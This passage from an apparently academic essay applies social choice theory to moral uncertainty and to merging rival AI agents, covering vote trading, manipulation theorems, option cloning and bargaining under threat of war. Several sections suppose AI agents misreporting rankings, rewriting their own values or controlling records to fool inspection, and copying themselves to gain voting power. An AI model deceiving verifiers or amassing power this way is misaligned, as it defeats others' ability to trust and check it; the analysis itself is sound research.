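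These problems remain even when parties look ahead. Casella and Macé consider parties who judge each trade by the result at the end of the whole sequence. In some cases, these parties cannot reach a point where trading stops. Once they begin trading, they can also never end at the Condorcet winner, because that is the result they started with and nobody would have gained from the trades.

### Vote trading in the laboratory

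Casella and Palfrey (2017), in *Trading Votes for Votes*, tested an earlier version of the theory on 85 university students. The students worked in committees of five, and each started with one vote on each of two or three proposals. Everyone could see how much each proposal was worth to each member and how many votes each member held. For two or three minutes, with extra time after each trade, they could offer to trade a vote on one proposal for a vote on another. If someone accepted, the person who made the offer saw what the trade would do and could still reject it. A computer then cast the votes according to their holders' interests, and the students earned money based on the results.

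Trading ended at a stopping point in 76% of rounds with two proposals and 64% of rounds with three. More than 80% of rounds ended within one trade of such a point. The theory also predicted who would gain or lose votes on each proposal. In all 29 cases where it predicted a change, the average number of votes moved in the predicted direction.

It predicted individual trades less well. Depending on the set of payoffs, only 17% to 26% of trades immediately benefited both sides, though random trading would have produced 1% to 3%. More than 40% of trades changed neither side's earnings. Students often collected extra votes on the proposals they cared about most, even when these votes did not affect the result. Casella and Palfrey suggest this was a precaution against later trades.

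Extra votes of this kind can make a majority too large for a single trade to overturn. This may help explain why the original result was the most common outcome under all three sets of payoffs, including the set for which the theory predicted a different result. Caution might limit the damage from the Riker–Brams paradox, but it could also block useful trades. The students knew one another's payoffs exactly, and rival agents might not.

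### Coalitions that can always be outbid

So far, the parties have voted on a fixed list of proposals. If they can keep proposing new packages, majority rule may not settle on any agreement. Suppose three parties vote on how to divide 99 units of a resource, and each wants as much as possible. Two of them could agree to take 49.5 each. The third could then offer one of them 60 and keep 39. The newly excluded party could respond with a better offer to either of the others. A majority can overturn any division, because whenever one party has a share, the other two can vote to split it between themselves. This is a majority cycle like the one in Jason's hiring decision, but here it arises because each party wants more.

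Voting can even leave all the parties worse off. Suppose someone proposes the following divisions in order, and each party votes for a new division whenever that division would give it more than the current one does.

| | Party 1 | Party 2 | Party 3 | Parties that vote for the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting division | 33 | 33 | 33 | – |
| First proposal | 0 | 34 | 34 | 2 and 3 |
| Second proposal | 1 | 0 | 35 | 1 and 3 |
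| Third proposal | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 and 2 |

Each proposal wins by two votes to one, and the parties waste almost the entire resource.

The political scientist Richard McKelvey proved a general result of this kind in 1976. It applies to majority rule under these conditions:

- Each option is a point in a space with at least two dimensions. If three agents were designing a successor, for example, the dimensions could be how fast it expands and how much it spends on defence.
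- Each party has an ideal point and prefers options closer to it.
- No option is unbeatable, so every point loses a majority vote to some other point.

Under these conditions, a finite chain of majority votes can lead from any point to any other. With three equally weighted parties, the last condition holds unless their ideal points lie on a straight line, in which case no other point can beat the middle party's ideal point. The theorem also doesn't apply when one party has more than half the votes, because that party can always secure its own ideal point.

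McKelvey's theorem requires only that the parties rank options by distance, so giving them cardinal utilities would not prevent the chain. But the theorem shows only that the chain exists. Someone can exploit it only if they control the order of the votes and the parties vote for whichever option they prefer at each step. A party that foresees where the chain leads may refuse to take part.

Someone who decides how to bundle proposals can cause similar harm. Casella and Macé describe an example by Odilon Câmara and Jon Eguia with three voters and three issues. Each issue is worth 3 to one voter and −2 to each of the others. All three fail in separate votes, and a single bill containing all three would fail too, since every voter would lose 1. But an agenda setter can cut each issue in half and write three bills, each combining halves of two different issues. Each bill benefits two voters and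 passes. All three issues therefore pass in full, and every voter loses 1. If one of several merging agents drafts the packages, the others need a way to reject the whole set as well as each package.

### Two parties, unanimity, binding deals and lotteries

With only two parties, neither the Riker–Brams paradox nor outbidding can occur, because everyone affected by a trade must consent to it and there is no third party to make a better offer. But under majority rule, a party with a majority gains nothing by trading, which is one reason Newberry and Ord prefer proportional chances voting.

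Among three or more parties, unanimity helps if it applies to trades. Party 1 would have vetoed the first trade in Riker and Brams's example. If each proposal needed unanimity instead, all six would fail because each has one opponent, and everyone would get 0 from the start. No pair could do better by withdrawing its objections, because the opponent of each proposal loses more from it than the other member of the pair gains. Only an agreement among all three to pass the whole set would give each of them 2. Uslaner and Davis (1975), in *The Paradox of Vote Trading*, found that a version of the paradox also holds when proposals need unanimous support. When parties divide a resource, unanimity also prevents outbidding, but it lets each party hold up the agreement to demand a larger share.

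Binding deals solve only some of the problems with trading votes. The trades in Riker and Brams's example are already binding, which locks in the harm each one does to the excluded party. In the division of 99 units, a binding contract between two parties stops the third from outbidding them, but it also lets them exclude the third permanently. The parties therefore have a strong reason to rush into the first coalition.

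Binding deals matter most when the decisions come one after another. If Jenny's choice about killing comes first, the utilitarian delegates concede first, and by the second vote the common-sense delegates have nothing left to gain from keeping their promise. Casella and Macé report a model in which sufficiently patient legislators keep such promises because they would otherwise lose support in later votes. In related experiments by Urs Fischbacher and Simeon Schudy, voters who could not make contracts cooperated only partly, and approved earlier proposals more often than later ones. Jenny can simply imagine that her delegates keep their word, but separate AI agents would need a way to enforce their deals.

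Proportional chances voting prevents outbidding when parties divide a resource, at least if they care only about the average amount they receive. If each of the three parties votes to take all 99 units, each has a one-in-three chance of getting them and expects 33. Two parties that form a coalition control two of the three votes, so together they can expect at most 66, the same as before. The third party still expects 33. A coalition can gain only by finding a use of the resource that its members value more.

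The rule does not remove the Riker–Brams paradox. Each of the six proposals starts with a two-thirds chance of passing, so each party expects 4/3. The same three trades reduce each proposal's chance to one-third and each party's expected value to 2/3. Under majority rule, the pairs would stop there. With a lottery, the last vote in favour of each proposal still has some value, so the pairs have a reason to trade those votes too. After three more trades, all six proposals are certain to fail and each party's expected value is 0. Under either rule, a party can trade away a vote that a third party was relying on.

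Casella and Macé conclude that vote trading between parties is usually inefficient. They find that rules letting each party move its own votes between decisions work better, in theory and in experiments. If each of Jenny's theories had two votes to divide between her choices, utilitarianism could put both on the donation and common-sense morality both on the killing. Under majority rule, each would win the choice that matters more to it, and neither could do better by moving its votes. The theories would not need to agree on terms or rely on each other's promises, though with more parties, each party would have to guess where the others would put their votes.

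## Inconsistent choices over a sequence of decisions

Parties can trade votes only on decisions that they consider together. If a merged agent holds a separate vote for each decision, its parties can't make those trades, and its choices can also contradict one another. For example, if Jason put only two applicants to the vote at a time, he would hire A over B, B over C and C over A. An agent that voted like this would be open to money pumps. Newberry and Ord call this inconsistency a major theoretical defect of the moral parliament, and one that My Favourite Option shares.

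### When an unchosen option disappears

The Borda rule breaks Contraction Consistency, since it picks C from Jason's three applicants but B if A withdraws. Over a sequence of decisions, this can waste work. Suppose three agents with Jason's weights and rankings are choosing between designs A, B and C for a successor. They vote for C and start building. Then a part needed only for A runs out, so they vote again, choose B and scrap their work. When the part is back in stock, they vote once more and return to C. They have changed designs twice and gained nothing, and anyone who controls the supply of the part could make them do it again.

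The broad version of the rule would avoid this, and MacAskill and colleagues think it would be reasonable to prefer it for that reason. But the narrow version is easier to apply, and it gives them a principled way to handle theories on which most options are incomparable, which might otherwise make every decision incomparable. They base their doubts about money pumps on the philosopher Arif Ahmed's argument that agents with cyclic preferences can avoid exploitation by regulating their own choices. Gustafsson replies that a very minimal form of backward induction, reasoning from the last choice to the first, is enough to rebut Ahmed.

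### One decision at a time, or all of them at once

Newberry and Ord describe a dilemma about how many decisions to settle in each vote. If the parliament votes on each decision separately, delegates cannot concede an early decision that matters little to their theory in return for a later one that matters more. The resulting sequence of choices can be worse, according to every theory, than another available sequence. Bundling decisions together reduces the problem, and a single vote on every choice in a person's life would remove it. But nobody could work out how such a vote would go, so it would offer little or no practical guidance.

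Rankings alone are enough to produce the first half of the dilemma. *Only a Dictatorship is Efficient or Neutral* (Benoît and Kornhauser, 2009) gives the example of three voters electing a sheriff, a judge and a fire chief, with two candidates, A and B, for each post.

| | Sheriff | Judge | Fire chief | Most important post |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voter 1 prefers | B | A | A | Sheriff |
| Voter 2 prefers | A | B | A | Judge |
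| Voter 3 prefers | A | A | B | Fire chief |

The A candidates win all three posts by two votes to one, and every voter has backed two of the three winners. But each voter would give up both of those wins to get their choice for the post they care about most, so all three voters would prefer the three B candidates.

Benoît and Kornhauser prove that this is a general problem for rules that fill each post using only the voters' rankings of the candidates for that post. With three or more posts, or with two posts and at least three candidates for one of them, the only such rule that never elects a Pareto-dominated team is a dictatorship, in which the same voter fills every post. This holds even if voters have different weights. Majority voting on two yes-or-no decisions never produces a Pareto-dominated outcome, because any two majorities share a member, who gets both first choices. The theorem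 covers rules that name a winner outright, but lotteries can also fail, as Jenny's two separate coin tosses did.

With only two agents of unequal strength, majority voting is already a dictatorship, so its choices are as consistent as the stronger agent's preferences.

### Fanaticism, timidity and transitivity

Newberry and Ord suspect that the parliament's inconsistency is hard to fix. Allotting delegates by credence alone prevents fanaticism, but it also keeps the parliament from taking into account which decisions have high stakes. They say that avoiding fanaticism almost necessarily means accepting intransitivity, and cite a result that Nick Beckstead proved in 2013.

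*A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* (Beckstead and Thomas, 2023) develops that result with a story about a dying person who holds a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to exchange it for a ticket worth 10 years that works with probability 0.999, then for one worth 100 years with probability 0.999², and so on. Each exchange multiplies the reward by ten and lowers the chance of getting it by only 0.1%. After 50,000 exchanges, the person has a ticket for 10^50,000 years that has less than one chance in 10²¹ of working.

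There are three ways to respond:

- Timidity: at some point, refuse a slight extra risk however large the possible gain.
- Recklessness: accept that the last ticket is better than the first, and in general give up any sure thing for a tiny chance of something good enough.
- Non-transitivity: say that each ticket is better than the one before, but that the last is not better than the first.

If every exchange is an improvement and "better than" is transitive, the last ticket must be better than the first. The argument uses only a ranking of the tickets, so lacking a utility function does not exempt an agent from it.

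Newberry and Ord equate recklessness with fanaticism. The tickets involve uncertainty about what will happen, though, and Newberry and Ord apply the result to moral uncertainty by analogy, without proving a version for parliaments. They suggest exploring whether some timid approach to moral uncertainty might work. Beckstead and Thomas point out a difficulty for the main alternative, which is that someone who uses expected utility theory to deal with uncertainty about value must be reckless if they have any credence in a reckless theory.

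### When the favourite theory changes

My Favourite Theory is a dictatorship, so it seems to be exempt from Benoît and Kornhauser's theorem. *In defence of my favourite theory* (Gustafsson and Torpman 2014) argued that it prescribes consistent choices over time. But a person's favourite theory can change, and Gustafsson later used this to argue against My Favourite Theory.

Someone has a credence of 1/2 in each of two theories, T1 and T2. They know that a new argument is about to raise their credence in one of them to 1/2 + ε, where ε is less than 1/4, but they don't know which. They will then choose between going up and going down, with these values:

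| | Going up | Going down |
|---|---|---|
| If the news favours T1 | 5 on T1, 1 on T2 | 4 on both |
| If the news favours T2 | 1 on T1, 5 on T2 | 4 on both |

My Favourite Theory says to go up in both cases, since the theory that the news favours always ranks going up first. To evaluate this plan on the assumption that T1 is true, we need the chance that the news will favour T1 if it is true. By Bayes' rule this is (1/2 + ε) × 1/2 ÷ 1/2, or 1/2 + ε. The expected value of always going up is therefore

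(1/2 + ε) × 5 + (1/2 − ε) × 1 = 3 + 4ε.

The same calculation applies if T2 is true. Always going down is worth 4 on either theory, which is more than 3 + 4ε whenever ε is below 1/4. If ε is 0.1, the person follows a plan worth 3.4 on both theories instead of one worth 4. Gustafsson's principle is that nobody should follow a plan if some other available plan has a higher expected value on every theory they have credence in. The principle doesn't require comparing the theories' units, because each calculation assumes that one theory is true.

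The options in this case depend on which theory the news supports, which may seem odd. Gustafsson has a second case in which they don't. A random event, independent of the news, decides whether going up is worth 7 on T1 and 1 on T2 or the reverse, and going down is always worth 6 on both. An agent who follows My Favourite Theory now goes up only when that is better on the theory they currently favour. That plan is worth 5 + 3ε on each theory, which is still less than the 6 from always going down if ε is below 1/3.

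Several other rules lead to the same choices. In the first case, My Favourite Option selects going up because that option is more likely to be right. The Borda rule gives going up a score of 2ε and going down −2ε. Equalising the theories' ranges turns their values into ones and zeros, so going up scores 1/2 + ε and going down 1/2 − ε. Variance normalisation gives the same result when there are only two options. All these rules discard or rescale the sizes of the theories' gains and losses, so their results don't reflect that the favoured theory gains one unit from going up while the other loses three.

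### What the argument assumes

Gustafsson's argument depends on an assumption stated in a footnote, that every theory in the examples measures value on an interval scale. If each theory's best outcome is set at 1, its worst at 0 and the middle one at m, always going up is worth 1/2 + ε and always going down is worth m. The first plan is therefore dominated only if m is greater than 1/2 + ε. In Gustafsson's example m is 0.75. If going down were worth 2 instead of 4, m would be 0.25 and both theories would prefer always going up, even though their rankings of the three outcomes would not change.

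For theories that only rank outcomes, the case therefore does not show that the Borda rule chooses a dominated plan. Gustafsson's objection is stronger against variance voting, which is meant for cardinal theories. Benoît and Kornhauser's election is the better objection to the Borda rule, because the rule is the same as majority voting when each post has two candidates, and the voters need only rank whole teams.

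MEC avoids the problem if the person keeps the same exchange rate between the theories throughout. With ε at 0.1, a person following MEC goes up after news for T1 only if a unit of T2's value is worth less than half a unit of T1's, and goes up after news for T2 only if it is worth more than two units of T1's. No single rate meets both conditions. Gustafsson thinks any exchange rate between moral theories is arbitrary, but concludes that MEC might still be the best approach because even an arbitrary rate makes choices consistent. Two agents with cardinal utilities can keep the rate they negotiated when they merged.

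### Committing to a plan

Someone could accept dominated plans by arguing that each choice was right given their credences at the time. Gustafsson replies that always going down has the higher expected value whichever theory is true, so moral uncertainty gives no reason to doubt that it is the better plan. This dispute about rationality matters little for merging agents, because if both expect to do better under a different agreement, they have a reason to sign that one.

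Another response is to choose a plan at the start and stick to it, which philosophers call *resolute choice*. Gustafsson's first case has four plans. Each theory ranks first the plan of going up only when the news supports that theory. Both theories rank always going down second and always going up third, so the Borda rule, applied to plans with equal credence in the two theories, selects always going down.

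Gustafsson has two objections to resolute choice. First, a resolute person ignores moral evidence that arrives after they make the plan, and there is no reason for one moment's credences to govern all later choices. Second, resolute choice lets options that are no longer available affect what the person should do now. These objections are weaker when the parties being merged are agents. A change in an agent's power is not evidence that its values are correct, and the moment of merging is special because that is when the parties consent.

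A harder problem is the number of plans. Alamdari, Ebadian and Procaccia (2024), in *Policy Aggregation*, consider parties that vote on a *policy*, a rule specifying what to do in every situation. One of their test problems has five warehouses, each in one of three conditions, and an inspector who can visit one warehouse or none at each step. That makes 243 situations with six possible actions in each, so there are more than 10¹⁸⁹ policies, even without counting those that randomise.

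Alamdari and colleagues solve this by measuring policies instead of listing them. They represent each policy as a point that records how often it leads to each action in each situation. Together the points form a solid, and a policy's Borda score from one party is the fraction of the solid's volume occupied by policies that the party likes no better. It is still not known how hard it is to find the exact winner, but standard optimisation software can approximate it. They also prove that there is always a policy that every party likes at least as much as about 37% of all policies.

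This makes a single vote on everything more practical when the environment is known. But each party needs a reward function, because a ranking of outcomes does not determine a ranking of policies whose results are uncertain. Using volume also brings back the problem of split options. Suppose three equal parties share a machine, and each wants it to spend as much time as possible on a different task. The volume-based Borda rule gives each task a third of the time. If the third task can be done in two equivalent ways and the model lists them as separate actions, the rule gives that task no time and divides the machine's time equally between the other two.

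Other rules take decisions in order but keep track of who has already won. *Proportional Aggregation of Preferences for Sequential Decision Making* (2023) examines three such rules. Proportional approval voting, which counts each further win for the same party a little less, always produces a Pareto-efficient sequence, but only by optimising the whole sequence at once, which is computationally hard. The Method of Equal Shares and Sequential Phragmén are easier to compute but can produce inefficient sequences. Efficiency here depends on how many decisions each party wins, not on how important those decisions are to the party. Proportional approval voting would still elect the three A candidates in Benoît and Kornhauser's example, because each voter wins two posts that way and only one with the B candidates.

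### When power shifts after a merger

A change in an agent's power corresponds to a change in credence in a theory. Suppose two equally strong agents merge, knowing that an event will soon make one of them stronger and that each has an even chance of being the one. If the merged agent then follows whichever is stronger, each agent in Gustafsson's first case gets 5 or 1 with equal probability, for an average of 3. Always going down would give both 4. The size of the shift no longer matters, because there is no true theory that the event could favour.

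The agents can prevent this by fixing their weights when they merge. If they count their units equally, going up always scores 6 and going down always scores 8, regardless of which agent has become stronger. Fixing the weights in a vote is not enough, since the voters in Benoît and Kornhauser's election had equal weights throughout. Agents that can only rank outcomes have no units of utility to weight, so they would have to agree on the plan itself.

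Critch and Russell (2017), in *Servant of Many Masters*, show that if the parties have the same beliefs, a policy is Pareto-optimal exactly when it maximises a weighted sum of their utilities with fixed weights. If their beliefs differ, the weights should change. In their example, a robot will divide a cake between Alice and Bob, who each value a whole cake at 30, half at 20 and none at 0. Alice is 90% sure the cake is red, and Bob is 90% sure it is green. Splitting the cake gives each of them 20. Giving it all to whoever is right about the colour gives each an expected 27 by their own beliefs, and no fixed weights can produce that policy.

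Critch and Russell prove that each party's weight should be its starting weight multiplied by the probability it originally assigned to what the robot has since observed. If Alice and Bob start with equal weights and the cake is red, the weights become 9 to 1 and Alice gets the whole cake. The weights change by a rule that both accepted in advance.

A shift in power can work the same way. If each of the two merged agents were more than 75% confident that it would become the stronger one, each would expect more than 4 from always going up and would choose that plan over always going down. They would in effect be betting on who gains power. The loser would then want to renegotiate, like Bob when he sees a red cake. Critch and Russell acknowledge that the arrangement works only if the parties remain willing to honour it after the bets are settled.

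## What changes when the voters are rival AI agents

An AI agent negotiating with a rival has to consider strategic voting, because it can't stipulate how the rival behaves. Newberry and Ord suggest setting strategic voting aside in a moral parliament, since whoever imagines the parliament can stipulate how its delegates behave. MacAskill and colleagues also give no weight to a common argument for Condorcet extensions, that voters can rarely profit from lying under them, because moral theories are not agents and can't lie about their rankings.

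### Lying about a ranking

Suppose agents P and Q have to choose one of four designs for a successor. Design a pursues only P's goals and d pursues only Q's. Designs b and c are compromises, and both agents prefer b to c.

| | Weight | Best | Second | Third | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0.6 | a | b | c | d |
| Q | 0.4 | d | b | c | a |

Under the Borda rule, each agent gives a design one point for every design it ranks below that one. If both agents are honest, b wins. But P can make its favourite win by pretending to prefer c to b, and Q can then retaliate with a false ranking of its own.

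| Reported rankings | a | b | c | d | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both honest | 1.8 | 2.0 | 1.0 | 1.2 | b |
| P reports a, c, b, d; Q is honest | 1.8 | 1.4 | 1.6 | 1.2 | a |
| P reports a, c, b, d; Q reports b, c, d, a | 1.8 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 0.4 | c |

In the last row the agents end up with c, although both prefer b to c. Q's reply is still reasonable, because once P has lied, Q can at best get b to tie with a, and c is the best design Q can be sure of getting.

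Whatever the two agents report, at least one of them would want to change its report. If P knows what Q will report, it can always make design a win by ranking a first and the other designs in the reverse of Q's order. If Q knows what P will report, it can always keep a from winning by ranking a last and putting first whichever other design P placed highest. If the agents submit sealed rankings at the same time, each has to guess the other's ranking, and the result may be any of the rows above.

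The other rules respond differently to P's lie.

| Rule | Both honest | P reports a, c, b, d |
|---|---|---|
| Majority rule | a | a |
| Proportional chances, no negotiation | a 60%, d 40% | a 60%, d 40% |
| Fallback bargaining | b | b and c tie |
| Borda | b | a |

Under majority rule, P has no reason to lie because it already gets its favourite. Proportional chances voting counts only first choices, so P's lie about b and c has no effect. In fallback bargaining, where the agents move down their rankings together until they both accept some design, neither agent can gain by lying in this case.

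Fallback bargaining is not always safe from misreporting. Suppose P's true ranking is a, b, c, d and Q's is b, a, c, d. If both report truthfully, a and b tie in the second round. P could make a the sole winner by reporting a, c, b, d. But if Q also misreported, as b, c, a, d, they would settle on c, which both actually rank third.

### Why honesty is so expensive

The philosopher Allan Gibbard and the economist Mark Satterthwaite independently proved in the 1970s that every reasonable rule of a certain kind has cases like these. Their theorem applies under three conditions:

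- The agents submit rankings, and may submit any ranking they like.
- The rule always names a single winner and never uses chance.
- At least three options can win.

Under these conditions, some agent can gain by lying in some situation unless the rule is a dictatorship, meaning that it always picks one particular agent's favourite among the possible winners. For P and Q, a rule of this kind can prevent such gains only if it always lets P choose the successor or always lets Q choose.

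Asking the agents for more than a ranking does not help. *Manipulation of Voting Schemes* (Gibbard 1973) derives the theorem from a more general result that applies whatever the participants submit. Among procedures that do not involve chance, only trivial ones can guarantee every participant a strategy that is best regardless of what the others do. P and Q would therefore have the same problem if they submitted utilities, lists of acceptable designs or bids.

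Restricting the possible rankings can prevent agents from gaining by lying. For example, suppose the designs lie on a line and each agent prefers the closer of any two designs on the same side of its favourite. The agents can then safely report their true favourites and choose the weighted median. But with only two agents, the weighted median is the favourite of the agent with more weight, so this is another dictatorship.

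Gibbard (1977), in *Manipulation of Schemes that Mix Voting with Chance*, extended the analysis to rules that turn rankings without ties into lotteries. Gibbard calls such a rule strategy-proof if no lie can raise an agent's expected utility, whatever utility function fits its ranking. Every strategy-proof rule is a lottery over *unilateral* rules, which ignore every ballot but one, and *duple* rules, which can only choose between two fixed options.

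One of Gibbard's example rules draws two options at random and holds a majority vote between them. With 60% of the weight, P decides every vote, so a wins with probability 1/2, b with 1/3 and c with 1/6. Neither agent can gain by lying, but one time in six they get c, which both consider worse than b.

If there are at least three options and the rule must never choose a Pareto-dominated one, the only rule left is random dictatorship, in which each agent has a fixed chance of making the choice. Gibbard credits this corollary to the economist Hugo Sonnenschein. If the chances equal the agents' weights, P and Q get option a with probability 60% and option d with probability 40%.

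Even this lottery can be worse for both agents than a compromise. Suppose each agent values its favourite at 1 and its rival's favourite at 0. If P values b at more than 0.6 and Q values it at more than 0.4, both would rather have b for certain than take the lottery. Gibbard uses a similar case to prove that if a strategy-proof rule never chooses a lottery when everyone would prefer another, it must be an outright dictatorship. So unless one of them becomes dictator, P and Q must accept a rule that sometimes rewards misreporting or one that sometimes misses a compromise they would both prefer.

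Later work has found that relaxing these conditions helps little. *Relaxed Notions of Condorcet-Consistency and Efficiency for Strategyproof Social Decision Schemes* (2022) considers rules that give dominated options a limited chance of winning. It shows that a strategy-proof rule with no element of random dictatorship must sometimes give a dominated option a probability of at least 1/m, where m is the number of options. For P and Q that is 25%, the same chance it would have if they picked an option at random.

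*Strategyproof Randomized Social Choice for Restricted Sets of Utility Functions* (2025) studies voting rules that only have to ensure that agents with certain utility functions can't gain by lying. If these include agents that are nearly indifferent between their two best options, no efficient rule can be much more decisive than a random dictatorship in which each agent is equally likely to be the dictator. According to *The Impossibility of Extending Random Dictatorship to Weak Preferences* (2015), no extension of random dictatorship to rankings with ties is both efficient and strategyproof, even under a much weaker definition of strategyproofness.

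### Reading values instead of asking for them

Unlike human voters, AI agents might be able to check each other's preferences by inspecting each other's code. If agent P stores its ranking in a form that agent Q can read, the voting rule could use that stored ranking instead of the one P reports.

The obvious obstacle is that P could send Q a program that ranks b above c while running a different one, so Q needs to verify which program P is running. Inspection may expose too much, because the files that contain P's values may also contain its military plans and the worst deal it would accept. P therefore has reasons to refuse inspection even if it intends to be honest about its ranking. A neutral machine that both agents have checked could read the files and report only the rankings, but P would still have to supply the right files.

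Even if P and Q solve both problems, inspection shows only P's current values, which may differ from the ones it had last week. Before the inspection, P could rewrite itself to rank c above b, or send a delegate that truly has this ranking. P loses nothing by the change if a wins. To detect it, Q would need a reliable history of how P got its values, and P probably controls the records.

An agent may also have no single ranking. The language models in Wasson and colleagues' study often reversed their judgements when the order of the two violations changed. Someone inspecting such a model would have to choose which of its answers to count, and that choice could decide the vote.

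### Adding options to the list

P can also get its way without lying. Suppose it proposes a fifth design, x, which is a slightly worse copy of a. The honest rankings are then a, x, b, c, d for P and d, b, c, a, x for Q.

| | a | x | b | c | d | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before P adds x | 1.8 | – | 2.0 | 1.0 | 1.2 | b |
| After P adds x | 2.8 | 1.8 | 2.4 | 1.4 | 1.6 | a |

Both agents rank a above x, so a gains a full point. Only Q ranks b above x, so b gains 0.4. Q can respond by adding four slightly worse copies of d, and d then beats a by 5.6 to 5.2. Each copy P adds raises a by 0.6 relative to d, while each copy Q adds raises d by 0.4 relative to a, so Q needs three copies to cancel two of P's. The agent that adds options last, or can generate them faster, has the advantage.

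The agents could agree to delete every design that both rank below the same alternative. That removes x, but P could instead propose x₁ and x₂, two versions of a with token concessions to Q. P ranks the designs a, x₁, x₂, b, c, d, and Q ranks them d, b, c, x₂, x₁, a. Neither new design is Pareto-dominated, because Q slightly prefers both to a. The totals are 3.0 for a, 2.8 for b and 2.8 for x₁, so a wins again.

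Adding options does not affect the outcome under majority rule or random dictatorship as long as first choices stay the same. Under fallback bargaining, adding one copy of option a does not change the outcome, but adding three does.

The agents are better protected if they fix the list before either studies the other's ranking. They could limit each side to the same number of proposals, or have a program generate designs from agreed specifications. But P and Q would then have to bargain over the specifications, which matter as much as the votes. A fixed list may also leave out a compromise that both would have preferred to everything on it.

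### Weights that an agent can change

In a moral parliament, a theory's weight is a person's credence in it, which should depend on the arguments for the theory and which the theory itself cannot change. But an AI agent whose weight comes from its power can increase that weight by gaining power, and copying itself may be the easiest way to do so.

Suppose P has 60% of the votes because it has three copies, Q has two, and each copy gets one vote. If Q makes two more copies of itself, it has four of the seven votes. Majority rule then elects d instead of a, and proportional chances voting raises the probability of d from 40% to 57%. The Borda rule still elects b, as it does whenever neither agent has more than two-thirds of the votes, but Q can get d by increasing its total to seven copies.

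Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, argue that many moral intuitions and practices rest on assumptions about human nature that need not hold for digital minds. For example, human institutions assume that new voters arrive slowly, but people can copy AIs far faster than they can produce new humans. A contributor to *Ideas wanted democracy in an em world*, a LessWrong discussion of societies of emulated human minds ("ems"), notes that giving each instance one vote would create a huge artificial restriction on making legal copies.

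Bonifacio and Fioravanti (2025), in *On voting rules satisfying false-name-proofness and participation*, study the problem for online votes, where one person can vote under many names. They set two conditions:

- False-name-proofness: no voter gains by casting the same ballot more than once.
- Participation: no voter does better by staying away than by voting.

Together these conditions force the rule to ignore duplicates. The first means that an extra copy of Q cannot improve the result for Q. The second means that it cannot make the result worse, because the copy is itself a voter with Q's preferences and must not regret voting. The number of agents with a given ranking therefore does not affect the result. Bonifacio and Fioravanti prove that no rule without lotteries can satisfy both conditions and also treat all options alike. A rule without lotteries that satisfies both must favour some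 options from the start, for example by making one of them the default.

Fallback bargaining with a fixed order for breaking ties passes both tests. A copy that submits Q's ranking accepts exactly what Q accepts, so it changes nothing. But Q could also create one copy that claims to rank b last and another that claims to rank c last. P ranks d last and Q ranks a last, so no design is acceptable to everyone until the fourth round, when all four tie. If the tie-breaking order starts with d, Q wins.

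Rules that withstand this stronger attack respond to very little. Bu proved in 2013 that such a rule must always choose the same option if it uses no lotteries, there are at least three options, and voters may submit any ranking. Bonifacio and Fioravanti report that Conitzer (2008) described the resistant rules that use lotteries, treat all voters and options alike, and satisfy participation. With some fixed probability, such a rule picks an option at random, each equally likely. Otherwise it draws two options at random and chooses the one that every voter prefers, or tosses a coin if they disagree. Even if the fixed probability is zero, P and Q get b only a third of the time, a and d a quarter of the time each, and c a sixth of the time, whatever the agents' power.

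The outlook is better if P and Q can vote on separate features of a successor. Bonifacio and Fioravanti describe a result by Fioravanti and Massó that applies when voters judge each feature on its own merits. A rule that adopts a feature only if everyone votes for it satisfies all their conditions, and so does one that adopts a feature if anyone votes for it. Under the unanimity rule, every agent has a veto that it can't strengthen by copying itself. Voting by feature stops working well when features interact. Bonifacio and Fioravanti give the example of a hiring committee that would gladly hire either Professor Borda or Professor Condorcet but expects chaos if the department hires both. They prove that if even one preference of this kind is allowed, any rule will lack at least one of the desirable properties.

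A group can also require agents to spend computing power or money on each vote, as some blockchain systems do to deter duplicate identities. But an agent with more resources can then cast more votes. The group can avoid this by giving each original agent a fixed allotment of votes that its copies must share, but someone then has to decide which AIs are copies. Q could train a new model from scratch to have the same ranking, and a genuine copy could change until it wanted something else.

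Weights based on military strength create an incentive to arm even if nobody intends to fight. Suppose two agents each have 100 units of resources. They plan to pool what they have left and divide it in proportion to their spending on arms. If one spends A and the other B, the first receives

A / (A + B) × (200 − A − B).

If either agent spends 50 units, the other also does best by spending 50. Each then receives 50 units. Without the arms race, each could have had 100, so the agents waste half of their resources even though they merge peacefully.

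To prevent this, the agents could set their weights as soon as they meet, using an estimate of what a later arms race would produce. Or they could agree to abide by the result of a simulated war. Both methods require accurate information about each side's forces. P may have a weapon that works only as a surprise, so proving it exists would make it useless. Agents that expect to meet a rival also have a reason to arm beforehand, when they have no one to make an agreement with.

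### When the alternative is a war

An AI agent that rejects a merger can fight instead, whereas a voter who abstains from an election is still bound by the result. The agent will therefore join only if it expects to do at least as well as it would in a war. Economists call this requirement a *participation constraint*, and none of the voting rules includes it.

Suppose P would win a war with probability 60%, and the war would destroy a quarter of what the winner gets. As before, each agent values its favourite design at 1 and its rival's at 0. War is then worth 0.6 × 0.75 = 0.45 to P and 0.4 × 0.75 = 0.30 to Q. Majority rule elects a, which is worth 0 to Q, so Q would rather fight. The Borda rule elects b, which may not satisfy P. If b is worth 0.5 to P, P accepts it. But if the war would destroy only a tenth of what the winner gets, war is worth 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.54 to P, and P rejects b.

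Proportional chances voting always does better than this war on average because it destroys nothing. The agents can tell this from their rankings alone, provided each prefers its own favourite undamaged by war and does not prefer its rival's favourite damaged. To choose between b and war, they need more than their rankings.

Before the draw, P and Q both prefer the lottery to war. But if the draw selects option a, Q gets 0 and would rather fight for its expected 0.30, so someone must disarm Q before the draw. A compromise worth more than war to both sides needs less enforcement, since neither has a reason to leave unless their relative power changes.

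One way to include the constraint is to let each agent veto every design it considers worse than war, then have the agents vote on the rest. Suppose each agent values b at 0.7 and c at 0.35, while P values war at 0.45 and Q values it at 0.30. P vetoes c and d, and Q vetoes a. That leaves only b, so even majority rule selects it. P's original lie about b and c no longer helps, because Q has vetoed a.

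This remedy requires each agent to compare every design with war, which an agent may be unable to do if it can rank only outcomes that are certain. Agents can also bluff. If the list contained one version of b that slightly favoured P and another that slightly favoured Q, each agent might claim that the rival's version was worse than war. If both did, no designs would be left and they would fight over a small difference.

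The political scientist James Fearon argued in 1995 that rational states fight destructive wars mainly because they have private information and an incentive to misrepresent it, or because they cannot commit to a peaceful bargain. Greater intelligence would not automatically remove either problem. Predicting the result of a war takes facts from both sides, and each side may gain by keeping some of its facts secret.

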